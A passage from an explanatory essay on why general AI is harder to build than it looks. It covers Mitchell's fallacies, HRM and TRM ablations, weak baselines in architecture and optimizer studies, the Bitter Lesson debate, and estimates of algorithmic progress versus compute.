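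People also have a bias about which subjects are hard to understand. Keil, Lockhart and Schlegel (2010), in *A Bump on a Bump*, chose everyday phenomena from physics, chemistry, biology, psychology and economics that adults had found equally difficult to explain. They asked college students and children from kindergarten to eighth grade to rate the difficulty. The children thought the natural sciences were harder than psychology. In another study, children thought questions about the brain were much harder than questions about thinking, though adults had again found the two equally hard.

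The bias was clearest in children, and Keil and colleagues suggested only that it may persist in adults in subtler forms. Still, it resembles outsiders' attitude to AI. Few people think they could design a chemical plant after reading one paragraph about it, but everyone remembers and plans, so a description of these abilities seems closer to complete.

### Naming a program's parts

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers were fooling themselves with names. A programmer might call a program's main loop UNDERSTAND and then believe that the program understood something. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". He recommended calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still persuade anyone, including himself, that it did some part of understanding.

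Moravec's cup program has lines with names such as Look-for-Cup and Pickup-Cup. If these are renamed G0035 and G0036, readers can't tell what the lines do, because all the apparent content was in the names. The planner, predictor and memory in an outsider's sketch of general intelligence are usually just labels too, and the designer still has to invent what goes inside them.

Mitchell made the same complaint about tests. By 2021 machines had beaten the human scores on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset and on a test of "reading comprehension", and news outlets reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the tests covered only a narrow version of each skill. A program could also do well without the skill the test was named after, by using statistical patterns in the questions, such as words that tend to appear near the answer.

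Words for mental states can describe a robot accurately, though. In Moravec's story, a separate routine detects the drop, takes control and makes the robot back away from the stairs. An onlooker might say it became frightened and forgot what it was doing. Moravec thought this was a fair description, since people say the same of an octopus that abandons a meal at a hint of danger. His onlooker is describing behaviour that has already occurred, whereas McDermott was complaining about programmers who name a behaviour and assume the code must produce it.

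### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell, who studies intelligence at the Santa Fe Institute, included wishful mnemonics among four fallacies that she thinks lead people to expect general AI too soon. She said they were well known in the field, but that many experts still fell for them:

- Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence.
- Easy things are easy and hard things are hard.
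- Names borrowed from human abilities describe what programs do.
- Intelligence is all in the brain.

In an online *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, the reviewer agreed that the continuum fallacy, which covers Dreyfus's first-step fallacy, is real, but thought Mitchell took it too far. Methods developed for one board game had carried over to other problems that involve searching through possible moves, which is how DeepMind got so quickly from AlphaGo, its Go program, to the more general MuZero. The reviewer also guessed that GPT-3 was about 1 per cent of the way to general intelligence, compared with 0.001 per cent for a chess program.

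Those percentages aren't based on any measurement, but the reviewer was right to separate the two cases. Mitchell's examples of over-praised first steps were Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3. Deep Blue and Watson led to little general-purpose technology. GPT-3's successors write software and solve very difficult mathematics problems, so calling GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence looks much more reasonable now than it did in 2021.

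The reviewer accepted Moravec's point that tasks easy for people can be hard for machines, but said that modern researchers had absorbed it. Mitchell had evidence that some had not. Herbert Simon once said that everything of interest in cognition happens above 100 milliseconds, "the time it takes you to recognize your mother", which excluded most of perception. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a leader in deep learning, said that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Mitchell thought Ng was vastly underestimating fast, unconscious thought. Ng's rule has since held up well for recognising objects and speech, but less well for the quick judgements people make as they handle things.

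Mitchell and the reviewer disagreed most about the body's role in intelligence. She argued that most AI research wrongly treats intelligence as separable from the body. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) reports a talk in which she said this fallacy leads people to expect common sense from data alone, without much interaction with the world. She also added a fifth fallacy, that one can describe intelligence "purely", without the goals, biases and limitations of whoever has it. The reviewer replied that if the body does some of our thinking, a machine needs only somewhat more computing power, perhaps 2, 10 or 100 times as much.

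That reply misses what Mitchell considered important. A commenter made a better case for giving AI a body. An AI that controls a robot with something like hands can move a toy block, then do something different or nothing, and compare the results. The commenter thought this would teach it cause and effect better than thousands of hours of video. The evidence since then is mixed. Language models have learned much common sense from writing, including the relative sizes of toy boxes and playpens, so interaction is less necessary than Mitchell expected. But household robots have progressed slowly, which suggests that reading is a poor substitute for interaction when the task is to move things.

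### Guessing where a model will fail

People who can explain how to do something can usually do it, so a good explanation is reasonable evidence of competence. Someone who can give a traveller clear directions to the station, for example, can nearly always walk there. But language models have often explained a task well and then failed to do it, which has surprised researchers as well as everyone else.

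Erdil and Barnett gave two examples from early 2025. Anthropic's model Claude had learned from many online guides to the video game *Pokémon Red*, and Erdil thought it could probably have told a stuck player what to do. But when Claude played the game itself, it took about 72 hours to get out of one cave. Barnett had been trying Operator, an OpenAI system that uses websites on a person's behalf. It sometimes kept rereading the same content, or got stuck on a page where the continue button wasn't labeled "next". Barnett thought a language model would have given a sensible answer if asked what to click.

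Both examples are anecdotes, and companies have since improved the systems involved, but they show why it is unsafe to judge a model the way we judge people. Erdil concluded that people had used "common sense" to mean knowledge of facts about the world, which models have plenty of, when it should also cover carrying out a plan and changing it when something goes wrong. Almost every adult can do that to some extent, so people rarely think of it as an ability.

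Failures can mislead observers too. GPT-5.6 Sol had much of the ability that one ARC-AGI-3 game required, but the test discarded the model's notes until OpenAI changed two settings. Before that change, observers might have concluded from frontier models' failures at the game that the models couldn't work out its rules.

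## Why do architecture ideas that sound right fail when they are built?

When outsiders sketch a general intelligence, they usually include a planner. People seem to decide what to do before they do it, so it seems natural to give a machine one part that plans and another that carries out the plan. Researchers have built systems like this, including the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). HRM has had far more independent testing than most new architectures, so we can see what its planner contributed.

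### Turning the sentence into a program

"Add a separate planning module" leaves open the decisions that any planner requires, and making the planner separate adds more. A plan could be a list of actions, a sentence or a string of numbers. The planner could see the problem itself or only the other part's results, and it could revise its plan after every step or only occasionally. If there are ten such decisions, with three reasonable options for each, 59,049 different systems fit the description. A builder who tries one of them and fails learns very little about the rest.

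Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, describe one set of choices. Their planner and worker are both small neural networks. Each keeps a state, a long list of numbers that it updates while working on a puzzle:

1. The worker updates its state twice, using the puzzle and the planner's current state.
2. The planner updates its state once, using the worker's result.
3. Both steps happen again, and the system reads an answer from the planner's state.
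4. The system starts another pass from the states it has reached, and makes up to 16 passes.

Wang and colleagues based the arrangement on the brain, where slower regions guide faster ones. Their model had 27 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, which is tiny by current standards, and they trained it on about 1,000 examples. They reported a score of 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5 per cent. HRM also did well on hard Sudokus and large mazes, where the language models in the comparison scored zero. Wang and colleagues called HRM a potential "transformative advancement" towards general-purpose reasoning, and posts about it on X drew more than four million views.

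### How a planner learns, or doesn't

HRM's training data contained puzzles and answers but no examples of good plans, so its planner had to learn from whether the final answer was right. After each attempt, the training procedure works backwards through the calculation and estimates, for every parameter, whether raising or lowering it would have reduced the error. This estimate is called the gradient.

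The gradient can fade or blow up as it travels back through a network, because each step multiplies it by some factor. After 50 steps, a factor of 0.9 leaves only half a per cent of the gradient, while a factor of 1.1 makes it more than a hundred times larger. *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units* (Le, Jaitly and Hinton, 2015) gave this as the reason recurrent networks, which feed their state back into themselves, have difficulty connecting distant events. Researchers had responded with elaborate architectures, but Le and colleagues used an ordinary recurrent network and chose initial weights that pass its state along unchanged.

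The LSTM, the best known of the elaborate architectures, shows how much can depend on one number. At each step it multiplies its memory by a "forget gate", a value between 0 and 1. If the gate's input starts near zero, the gate is about 0.5, and after 20 steps about a millionth of the original memory remains. Adding 1 to the input raises the gate to about 0.73, which leaves about 1/500 of the original memory after 20 steps.

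Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *An empirical exploration of recurrent network architectures*, evaluated more than ten thousand recurrent designs to find out whether any was much better than the LSTM. They found one that beat both the LSTM and its main rival, the GRU, but only on some tasks. They also found that adding a bias of 1 to the LSTM's forget gate closed the gap between the LSTM and the GRU. Anyone who had compared the two without that bias might have concluded that the GRU was the better architecture.

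HRM's designers kept the gradient's path short by tracing errors back through only the last two of the six updates in a pass. A theorem justifies this shortcut if the states have settled, meaning that another update would not change them. Jolicoeur-Martineau argued in *Less is More* (2025) that HRM's states were unlikely to have settled after so few updates. In a smaller model built on the same principles, tracing errors through a full cycle of updates raised accuracy on a set of very hard Sudokus from 56.5 to 87.4 per cent.

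The shortcut lowered that model's score by 31 points, yet a program that uses it runs normally. Mistakes in ordinary software often cause a crash or an absurd result. A neural network tends to adapt to a faulty part, so the only symptom is a lower score, and nobody knows how high the score might have been without the fault. A builder who gets a disappointing result can't easily tell whether the idea is bad or the program has a mistake.

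A planner can also fail to learn anything useful because the rest of the system doesn't need it. If the worker can reduce the error alone, training does little to make the planner produce useful plans or the worker follow them. Removing the planner would then barely change the score, even though it still appears in the system's diagram.

### What HRM's planner contributed

Researchers test for this with an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to see how much it matters. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025) reports ablations of HRM. ARC Prize first tested the model on puzzles that had never been public, where it scored 32 per cent, about nine points below its score on the public set. That drop was at the high end of normal, but too small to suggest that the original result was spurious. ARC Prize called the score impressive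 for such a small model.

ARC Prize then replaced the planner and worker with an ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The transformer had the same number of parameters as HRM and, without any tuning, came within about five points of it. HRM used more compute, which may explain part of the gap.

Most of the performance came from the repeated passes, which Wang and colleagues had described much less fully. Going from one pass to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. The passes helped more by improving training than by adding more computation during the test. A model trained with up to 16 passes but allowed only one on the test still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

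The model had also learned less general reasoning than its score suggested. HRM gives every puzzle an identification code and has to learn which rule belongs to which code, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose code it never saw in training. When ARC Prize removed 560 other puzzles from the training data and left only the worked examples from the puzzles HRM would later face, its score on the public set fell only from 41 to 31 per cent.

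Jolicoeur-Martineau dropped the hierarchy altogether. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one two-layer network for both jobs. It keeps one list of numbers for its current answer and another for its working. With 7 million parameters, it scored 44.6 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, compared with 40.3 per cent for HRM. The table shows what happened on the Sudokus when Jolicoeur-Martineau changed one part at a time.

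| Model | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate networks for the two jobs | 82.4% |
| TRM with four layers and fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
| TRM with seven lists of numbers | 77.6% |
| TRM with one list of numbers | 71.9% |
| TRM with the gradient shortcut | 56.5% |

Using separate networks for the planner and the worker made the model worse. One network could already distinguish the two jobs, because its inputs include the puzzle for only one of them. A second network therefore doubled the parameters without adding anything the first couldn't learn. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks did worse because they memorised the small training set, but has no theory to explain why repetition helps so much.

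Even these results depend on the task. The version of TRM that solved 87.4 per cent of the Sudokus replaces attention, the transformer component that lets every position in the input draw on every other, with something simpler. The version with attention solved only 74.7 per cent. Judged on Sudokus alone, attention would look like a mistake, but the version without it solved none of the mazes and scored 29.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1.

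TRM won first place in the paper awards at ARC Prize's 2025 competition, but it inherited HRM's limits. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports two checks of the version that ARC Prize had verified. Letting the model vote across 1,000 attempts added 10.75 points, and giving it a blank or random puzzle code cut its accuracy to zero. TRM also scored well below the best large models even at the time, since Grok 4 scored 66.7 per cent in Jolicoeur-Martineau's own comparison.

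*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) later found that HRM's state can settle on several solutions to a puzzle, some of them wrong, and that the model usually keeps the first one it reaches. The study calls this guessing, and its fixes improved performance significantly. People can't check for guessing by reading the planner's plans, because the model reasons in lists of numbers. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this removes the most accessible record of what the model did. If the two modules had meaningless names of the kind Drew McDermott recommended, readers would have less reason to credit HRM's score to planning.

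HRM still produced something useful, but it was repeated refinement rather than the part that made the idea sound right. According to ARC Prize's review of the 2025 competition, repeated refinement plays a key role in training very small networks that do unusually well for their size. HRM has also inspired a growing family of models.

Sapient Intelligence, the company behind HRM, has since tried to extend the architecture to language. The feedback loops that had worked on puzzles made training on language unstable, according to The Indian Express' *What is HRM-Text, a new frontier-level AI model built from scratch*. The company's researchers had to develop a new way to keep the internal signals steady, and they began training with short loops before lengthening them.

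Sapient Intelligence (2026) claims that the resulting model, HRM-Text, scored 60.7 per cent on MMLU after about $1,000 of training. That would be remarkably cheap, although the best models had passed that score by mid-2022. The company changed the training data as well as the architecture, using pairs of instructions and answers, which resemble test questions more than ordinary web text does. Someone would have to train an ordinary transformer of the same size on the same pairs to find out how much the architecture helps.

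### How half of the reported gains can be false

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) attracted enough attention that other people tested which of its components produced its results. Most new architectures don't get that attention, so readers have only the original result to rely on. Many of those results will be wrong, even if every researcher is honest and competent.

Suppose researchers try 100 ideas, of which 5 really help. Their test detects 80 per cent of real gains, but by chance it also passes 5 per cent of useless ideas. On average, it will pass 4 of the 5 good ideas and 4.75 of the 95 useless ones. If the researchers publish whatever passes, fewer than half of the published gains will be real.

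Weak baselines make this much worse. A baseline is the existing method that a new idea has to beat, and researchers usually spend more time adjusting their own method than adjusting the baseline. If this lets a fifth of the useless ideas pass, there would be 19 false successes alongside the 4 true ones.

| Situation | Real gains | False gains | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair test, 5 good ideas in 100 | 4 | 4.75 | 46% |
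| Weak baseline, 5 good ideas in 100 | 4 | 19 | 17% |
| Fair test, 20 good ideas in 100 | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Two independent fair tests, 5 good ideas in 100 | 3.2 | 0.24 | 93% |

These rates are only illustrative. Nobody knows the true share of good ideas, and the third row shows how much that share matters. The last row shows why replication is so valuable, but this holds only if the second test is independent. A second group that copies the first group's code will also copy its weak baseline, and most of the 19 false successes will pass again.

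Readers also rarely learn about the ideas that failed, because few papers list them. Jolicoeur-Martineau did list several, including one that stopped training on a puzzle only once the model had solved it.

### Testing many ideas under the same conditions

The best evidence about published ideas comes from studies that rebuild many of them in one program and train the resulting models in the same way. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, did this for more than 40 changes to the transformer. They roughly matched each changed model to a baseline of 223 million parameters, in either parameter count or computation, trained it on the same text, and tested it on language understanding, summarising, question answering and translation.

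Most of the architecture changes that Narang and colleagues tested did not meaningfully improve the model. The exceptions were mostly small adjustments, changes that made the model larger or slower, or ideas first developed in the same codebase they used for the tests. The last group is worrying because it suggests that some ideas help only in the code where their inventors refined them.

Mistakes in rebuilding the ideas could have produced the same pattern, so Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. All 6 who replied said it was correct. Poor tuning was another possible cause, so the team tried 25 different settings for the Universal Transformer, a design that applies the same layer repeatedly. Its loss, which measures how badly a model predicts missing text, fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the 2.182 the baseline had reached with no extra tuning.

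In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes and a baseline model with 1.2 billion parameters. They scored each model on 12 sets of questions about language, common sense and general knowledge. They also trained the baseline from three different random starting points to measure how much the score varies by chance, which was typically about 0.2 percentage points.

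Of the 19 changes tested, six seemed to help, six seemed to hurt, and seven made no clear difference. But across 19 tests that each have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 62 per cent. After Zhao and colleagues corrected for this, only two improvements remained, with gains of 0.9 and 0.7 points. They then tried both changes in models with 3 billion parameters. One of them, HybridNorm, rearranges the steps that keep signals at a steady size. Training with it broke down in all three attempts, at nearly the same stage each time. Only Softpick, a one-line change to attention, passed both tests.

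The results from the larger models, however, are more encouraging than the paper's title. Zhao and colleagues finished training models with seven of the more promising changes at 3 billion parameters, including some that had failed the strict test, and all seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They trained the baseline only once at this size, so an unlucky run could have made every change look better than it was. But if scores vary as little at 3 billion parameters as at 1.2 billion, that run would have to have been very unlucky. The strict test probably rejected some changes that do help. The changes also ranked differently in the larger models, where a combination that had come seventh in the smaller ones came first.

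Researchers can miss a failure if they look only at the loss. Replacing one standard formula in attention with a simpler one, the sigmoid, raised the loss by only 2.4 per cent but lowered the model's average score on the question sets by 16 points.

Both studies held the training settings fixed, which favours the baseline because researchers have spent years finding settings that suit it. Narang and colleagues reply that a truly useful change shouldn't need delicate adjustment. That standard is reasonable for someone adding a part to an existing system, but harsh for an unfamiliar design. Zhao and colleagues also tested only a simplified version of one idea, hyper-connections, because their shared program couldn't accommodate the full one, so its failure is little evidence against the original.

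### Weak baselines and shrinking gains

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned each optimizer they studied separately. An optimizer is the procedure that uses the gradient to adjust a network's parameters. It isn't part of the architecture, but researchers test new ones in much the same way. Language models are usually trained with AdamW, and researchers who propose alternatives commonly claim that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times faster.

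Much of that advantage came from comparisons with badly tuned versions of AdamW. Several papers had copied AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, could make AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. A new optimizer no better than AdamW could therefore seem twice as fast if its inventors tuned its learning rate but not AdamW's.

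Using identical settings doesn't solve this problem. An optimizer called Lion works best with about six times as much weight decay, a steady pull of the parameters towards zero, as AdamW does. So Wen and colleagues adjusted the settings of 11 optimizers, including AdamW, one at a time until no further change helped. They then asked how much more data AdamW would need to match each rival. No rival was more than 1.4 times as efficient, and the advantage shrank as models grew:

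- With 0.1 billion parameters, the best optimizers were up to 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW.
- With 1.2 billion, they were about 1.1 times as efficient and no longer did better on practical tasks.
- With 7 billion, a projection from the smaller models had Muon, one of the leading rivals, doing slightly worse than AdamW.

The last figure is an extrapolation well beyond anything the team trained. The other two suggest that a genuine result on a small model can mislead people who build large ones.

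Careful researchers can still get the baseline wrong. The inventors of an optimizer called Sophia, who claimed it was twice as fast as AdamW, had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly. But their program didn't fully shuffle the training text, which greatly lowered AdamW's best learning rate. With properly shuffled text, Wen and colleagues found no significant advantage for Sophia in models below half a billion parameters. Soap's inventors had tuned AdamW separately and claimed a speed-up of only 1.4 times, which was among the claims closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

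Good comparisons can also disagree. A parallel study by Semenov and colleagues ranked two other optimizers above Muon. Wen and colleagues think this was largely because Semenov's team processed less text between adjustments, which suited its smaller number of chips. The best optimizer may therefore depend on the computer used.

### Ideas that survived

Some ideas have passed every test of this kind. Attention began in 2014 as an addition to translation programs, which had to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers before translating it. Attention let them look back at individual words. In 2017 a team at Google built the transformer by keeping attention and removing the recurrent network around it. Narang and colleagues observed that the most widely used models still followed the original design closely, and the baseline Zhao and colleagues used five years later has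 the same basic structure.

A plain image-recognition network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20, even on the images it had trained on. The deeper network should have done at least as well, since its extra layers could simply pass their input along. In 2015, a team at Microsoft solved this problem by introducing residual connections, which let a layer add a correction to its input instead of replacing it. This gives the gradient a direct route back through the network, and the team was able to train networks with 152 layers.

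Mixture-of-experts divides part of a network into many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each word to only a few of them. The network can then have far more parameters without much more calculation per word. Narang and colleagues found that it helped, and many of the largest language models now use it. When Jolicoeur-Martineau tried it in TRM, which has small training sets, accuracy dropped sharply. The extra parameters help a model trained on vast amounts of text, but they made it easier for TRM to memorise its examples.

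Experts differ from the planner's specialised modules in how their roles are decided. The designers of a mixture-of-experts model usually build a way to divide the work and let training determine the division, whereas Wang and colleagues decided in advance that one network would plan and the other would carry out the details.

The Muon optimizer's success is less certain. Muon adjusts a whole grid of parameters together instead of treating each one separately. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a variant to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. This shows that Muon can work at a very large scale and that a company with a lot to lose thought it worthwhile. The training run doesn't show how much faster Muon was than a well-tuned AdamW would have been.

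Hybrids with linear attention are the most serious current alternative to the standard transformer. Ordinary attention compares each word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work only doubles. But a fixed-size summary loses details, such as a telephone number many pages back, so hybrids use linear attention in most layers and ordinary attention in the rest.

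In late 2025 Moonshot AI and Alibaba's Qwen team both released hybrid models with about three linear attention layers for every ordinary one, and reported that they matched or beat standard transformers while handling long texts much faster. MiniMax had built a large hybrid earlier that year but returned to ordinary attention for its next model, because it found weaknesses in complicated reasoning that smaller tests had not revealed. Some companies have matched transformers with hybrids, but hybrids haven't clearly replaced them.

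Most of the famous successes in architecture help information or gradients move through a network, or let the network store more for the same amount of calculation. None of them prescribes how the system should think. But this pattern comes from a handful of examples chosen after the fact, and plenty of failed ideas probably fit it too, so it would be unwise to use it to predict which new ideas will work.

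Ideas can also succeed without sounding good beforehand. SwiGLU, a small change to the formula inside each layer, improved results for Narang and colleagues and is now part of the baseline that Zhao and colleagues tried to beat. Noam Shazeer, who proposed it in 2020, had no explanation for its success and jokingly credited "divine benevolence". Each successful idea added to the baseline makes it harder to beat, so a new idea has to be better than everything that has worked so far.

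### What a new idea should have to pass

Someone who proposes a planner, or any other new part, could reasonably expect other people to believe in it after five checks:

1. Tune the baseline as carefully as the new system.
2. Train both several times from different random starts, and report how many other ideas were tried.
3. Replace the new part with an ordinary one that uses the same amount of compute.
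4. Compare the systems at several sizes, at the end of training, on practical tasks as well as loss.
5. Have another group rebuild the idea in its own code.

HRM's planner does badly on the third check because the ordinary transformer performed almost as well as HRM. The repeated passes do much better, since they caused a large gain in ARC Prize's experiments and Jolicoeur-Martineau kept them in a different design that beat HRM. Neither the planner nor the repeated passes have yet had a thorough independent test at the size of a modern language model.

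The fourth check is the hardest for an outsider to afford. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained TRM for the ARC puzzles on four high-end chips in about three days. Zhao and colleagues needed 16 chips for about three days to train each of their 3-billion-parameter models, nine times as many chip-hours as a 1.2-billion-parameter run. Even those larger models are far smaller than the ones AI companies sell. One person can come up with a good architecture and show that it works on puzzles, but testing it at full size usually takes a company's computers.

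## How much of the progress came from new ideas, and how much from computing power and data?

If so few people can afford a full-size test, a lack of computing power may have held AI research back more than a lack of ideas. The field's founders thought the opposite in 1955, when they said the major obstacle was their own inability to write good enough programs. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Hans Moravec recalls that his adviser, John McCarthy, continued to hold this view, writing in many essays that existing computers were sufficient for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec himself first estimated that the computers were about a million times too slow.

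### Moravec's comparison with the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based a later estimate on the retina, a part of the nervous system whose job robot vision programs can imitate:

1. A human retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS (1 MIPS is a million instructions a second).
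3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS.

The third step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the weakest. Moravec scaled by volume, but he also estimated that the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. Scaling by neurons gives an answer a hundred times smaller. He cited Deep Blue as support because it played chess with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. He had no separate evidence for that fraction, so the match adds little support for his estimate.

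Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030, and high-end graphics cards already do roughly that many simple calculations a second. But his figure is for running a finished program. It doesn't include the computing needed to train the program or the work of finding out what to train.

The historical evidence in Moravec (1998), *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, is more persuasive. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. The early laboratories had some of the world's largest computers, but as budgets tightened and research groups multiplied, researchers moved to cheaper machines that were no faster. By 1990 a $1,000 personal computer supplied the same 1 MIPS. After that the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began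 to read text and recognise speech usefully. Moravec concluded that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power".

Chess was the main exception to the freeze in computing power, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. AI also improved most steadily at chess. Moravec attributes this improvement to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, better scoring of positions and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore.

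Robin Hanson asked Moravec in 1998 whether the field should therefore give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest. The objection is fair, because a faster computer helps only researchers who have a program that can use it. Chess researchers had one, since a search program looks further ahead on a faster machine without being changed. Most other researchers in 1970 did not, and it's hard to know whether better machines would have helped them find one sooner.

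### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew a broader conclusion from the same history. Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in learning from reward, argued that general methods that can use more computation have ended up far ahead of methods that rely on human knowledge. He named two that seem to improve indefinitely with computation: search and learning. His evidence comes from four fields:

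- *Chess.* Most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when massive search beat Kasparov in 1997.
- *Go.* The same thing happened about twenty years later. Programs also learned to judge positions by playing themselves.
- *Speech.* In a competition in the 1970s sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Statistical methods that did much more computation won.
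- *Vision.* Researchers wrote programs to look for edges, cylinders and other hand-chosen features. Neural networks that learn their own features replaced them.

Sutton thinks researchers repeat the mistake because building their own knowledge into a system is satisfying and always helps at first. The gains level off over a few years, and by then computers are much faster and a simpler system has overtaken the hand-built one.

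If Sutton is right, the outsider's sketch of memory, planner and predictor is the wrong kind of idea, because it copies how people think they think. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's planner fits this pattern, since it added little to the model's score. Sutton also calls the contents of a mind "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and wants researchers to build only the methods a machine can use to discover those contents.

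His examples are all successes, though. The essay doesn't include researchers who used a lot of computation on methods that failed, so it can't show how often the strategy works. The successful methods were also ideas that someone had to think of.

### Where the human design went

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that the winning methods still relied on human ingenuity but applied it in a different place. His main example is the convolutional network, which slides the same small feature detector across a whole image. Without this design, a network would have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner of the picture, which Brooks thought would increase the computation needed for learning by many orders of magnitude.

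People also choose the network's design and training procedure, and they collect and label its examples. Brooks described a network for self-driving cars that classified a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would have known that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. Brooks argued that adding labelled pictures until the network learns this is just another way of building the knowledge in.

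Sutton had already listed convolution among the things modern vision systems use, so he and Brooks disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. One of Brooks's readers suggested a useful compromise, which is to build in knowledge that excludes wrong solutions but not right ones. Convolution does this, because a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left, but a rule that every cup has a handle would wrongly exclude cups without one.

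Brooks was less successful as a forecaster. He said that training costs beyond the reach of individuals and university departments were "not a sustainable model" for progress. Universities did fall behind, but companies have kept paying, and capabilities have kept improving. His objection to labelling is also weaker now, since language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, though people still put great effort into choosing it.

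### A 1989 network with modern methods

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy ran a very small experiment to separate the effect of ideas from that of data. He rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had published in 1989, which learned to read handwritten digits from 7,291 images. The network had about 9,760 parameters and originally took three days to train on a workstation, compared with 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The original images seem to be lost, so he used shrunken pictures from a later collection.

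He then added modern methods one after another, without changing the network's size or collecting any more images.

| Methods used | Errors on new digits |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's copy of the 1989 network | 4.09% |
| Plus a modern measure of error for training | 4.38% |
| Plus a modern optimizer, AdamW | 3.59% |
| Plus shifting the training images by up to a pixel | 2.19% |
| Plus dropout and a simpler formula inside each unit | 1.59% |

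Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Dropout and the shifted images both help prevent memorising, which was the old network's main problem. Together the changes removed about 60 per cent of the errors, but the final version took almost four times as long to train, or nearly twelve days on the 1989 workstation.

Karpathy also tried using 50,000 images, which reduced the error rate from 4.09 to 2.74 per cent with the old methods. Adding the new methods reduced it to 1.25 per cent.

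As these figures show, the share of progress credited to ideas depends on which change is added first. Together, the new methods and the extra images removed 2.84 percentage points of error. If the new methods are added first, they account for 2.50 points, or 88 per cent of the improvement. If the extra images are added first, the new methods account for only 1.49 points, or 52 per cent. Averaging the two orders attributes 70 per cent to the methods and 30 per cent to the data.

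The experiment can't show how much bigger computers help, because the network stayed tiny. Karpathy found that several well-known ideas didn't improve it. A miniature transformer did worse than the old convolutional design, and residual connections matter mainly in much larger networks. He concluded that even if he had gone back to 1989 with 33 years of hindsight, he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

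### How to measure better methods

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a system needs to reach the same performance after its methods improve. Suppose last year's method needed 900 units of compute to score 60 on a test and this year's needs 300, so efficiency has tripled. If a company also uses four times as much compute, it can do what would have taken twelve times as much with the old method. Researchers call this combined figure effective compute.

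Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the rate from more than 200 language model results published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a formula for a model's loss, L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that no model can avoid. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from results. Increasing N or D makes one of the last two terms smaller. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods have the same effect as increasing N and D by a steady percentage each year, then found the percentages that best fitted the published models.

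"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore rose nearly threefold a year, which compounds to about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. The compute used for training grew about a million-fold over the same period.

Ho and colleagues divided the credit using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over the possible orders, the same method that gave the 70 and 30 per cent above. They attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to scaling, meaning larger models and more data, and 5 to 40 per cent to better methods. Scaling accounted for about 81 per cent of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, and about 93 per cent from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3.

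Both figures depend on extrapolation. The data contain no direct gain of even 10,000 times, and Ho and colleagues warned that a modern method might not help at all in a very small model. They also couldn't separate better algorithms from better-quality text, so some of the gain credited to "methods" came from better data.

### Why the estimates differ

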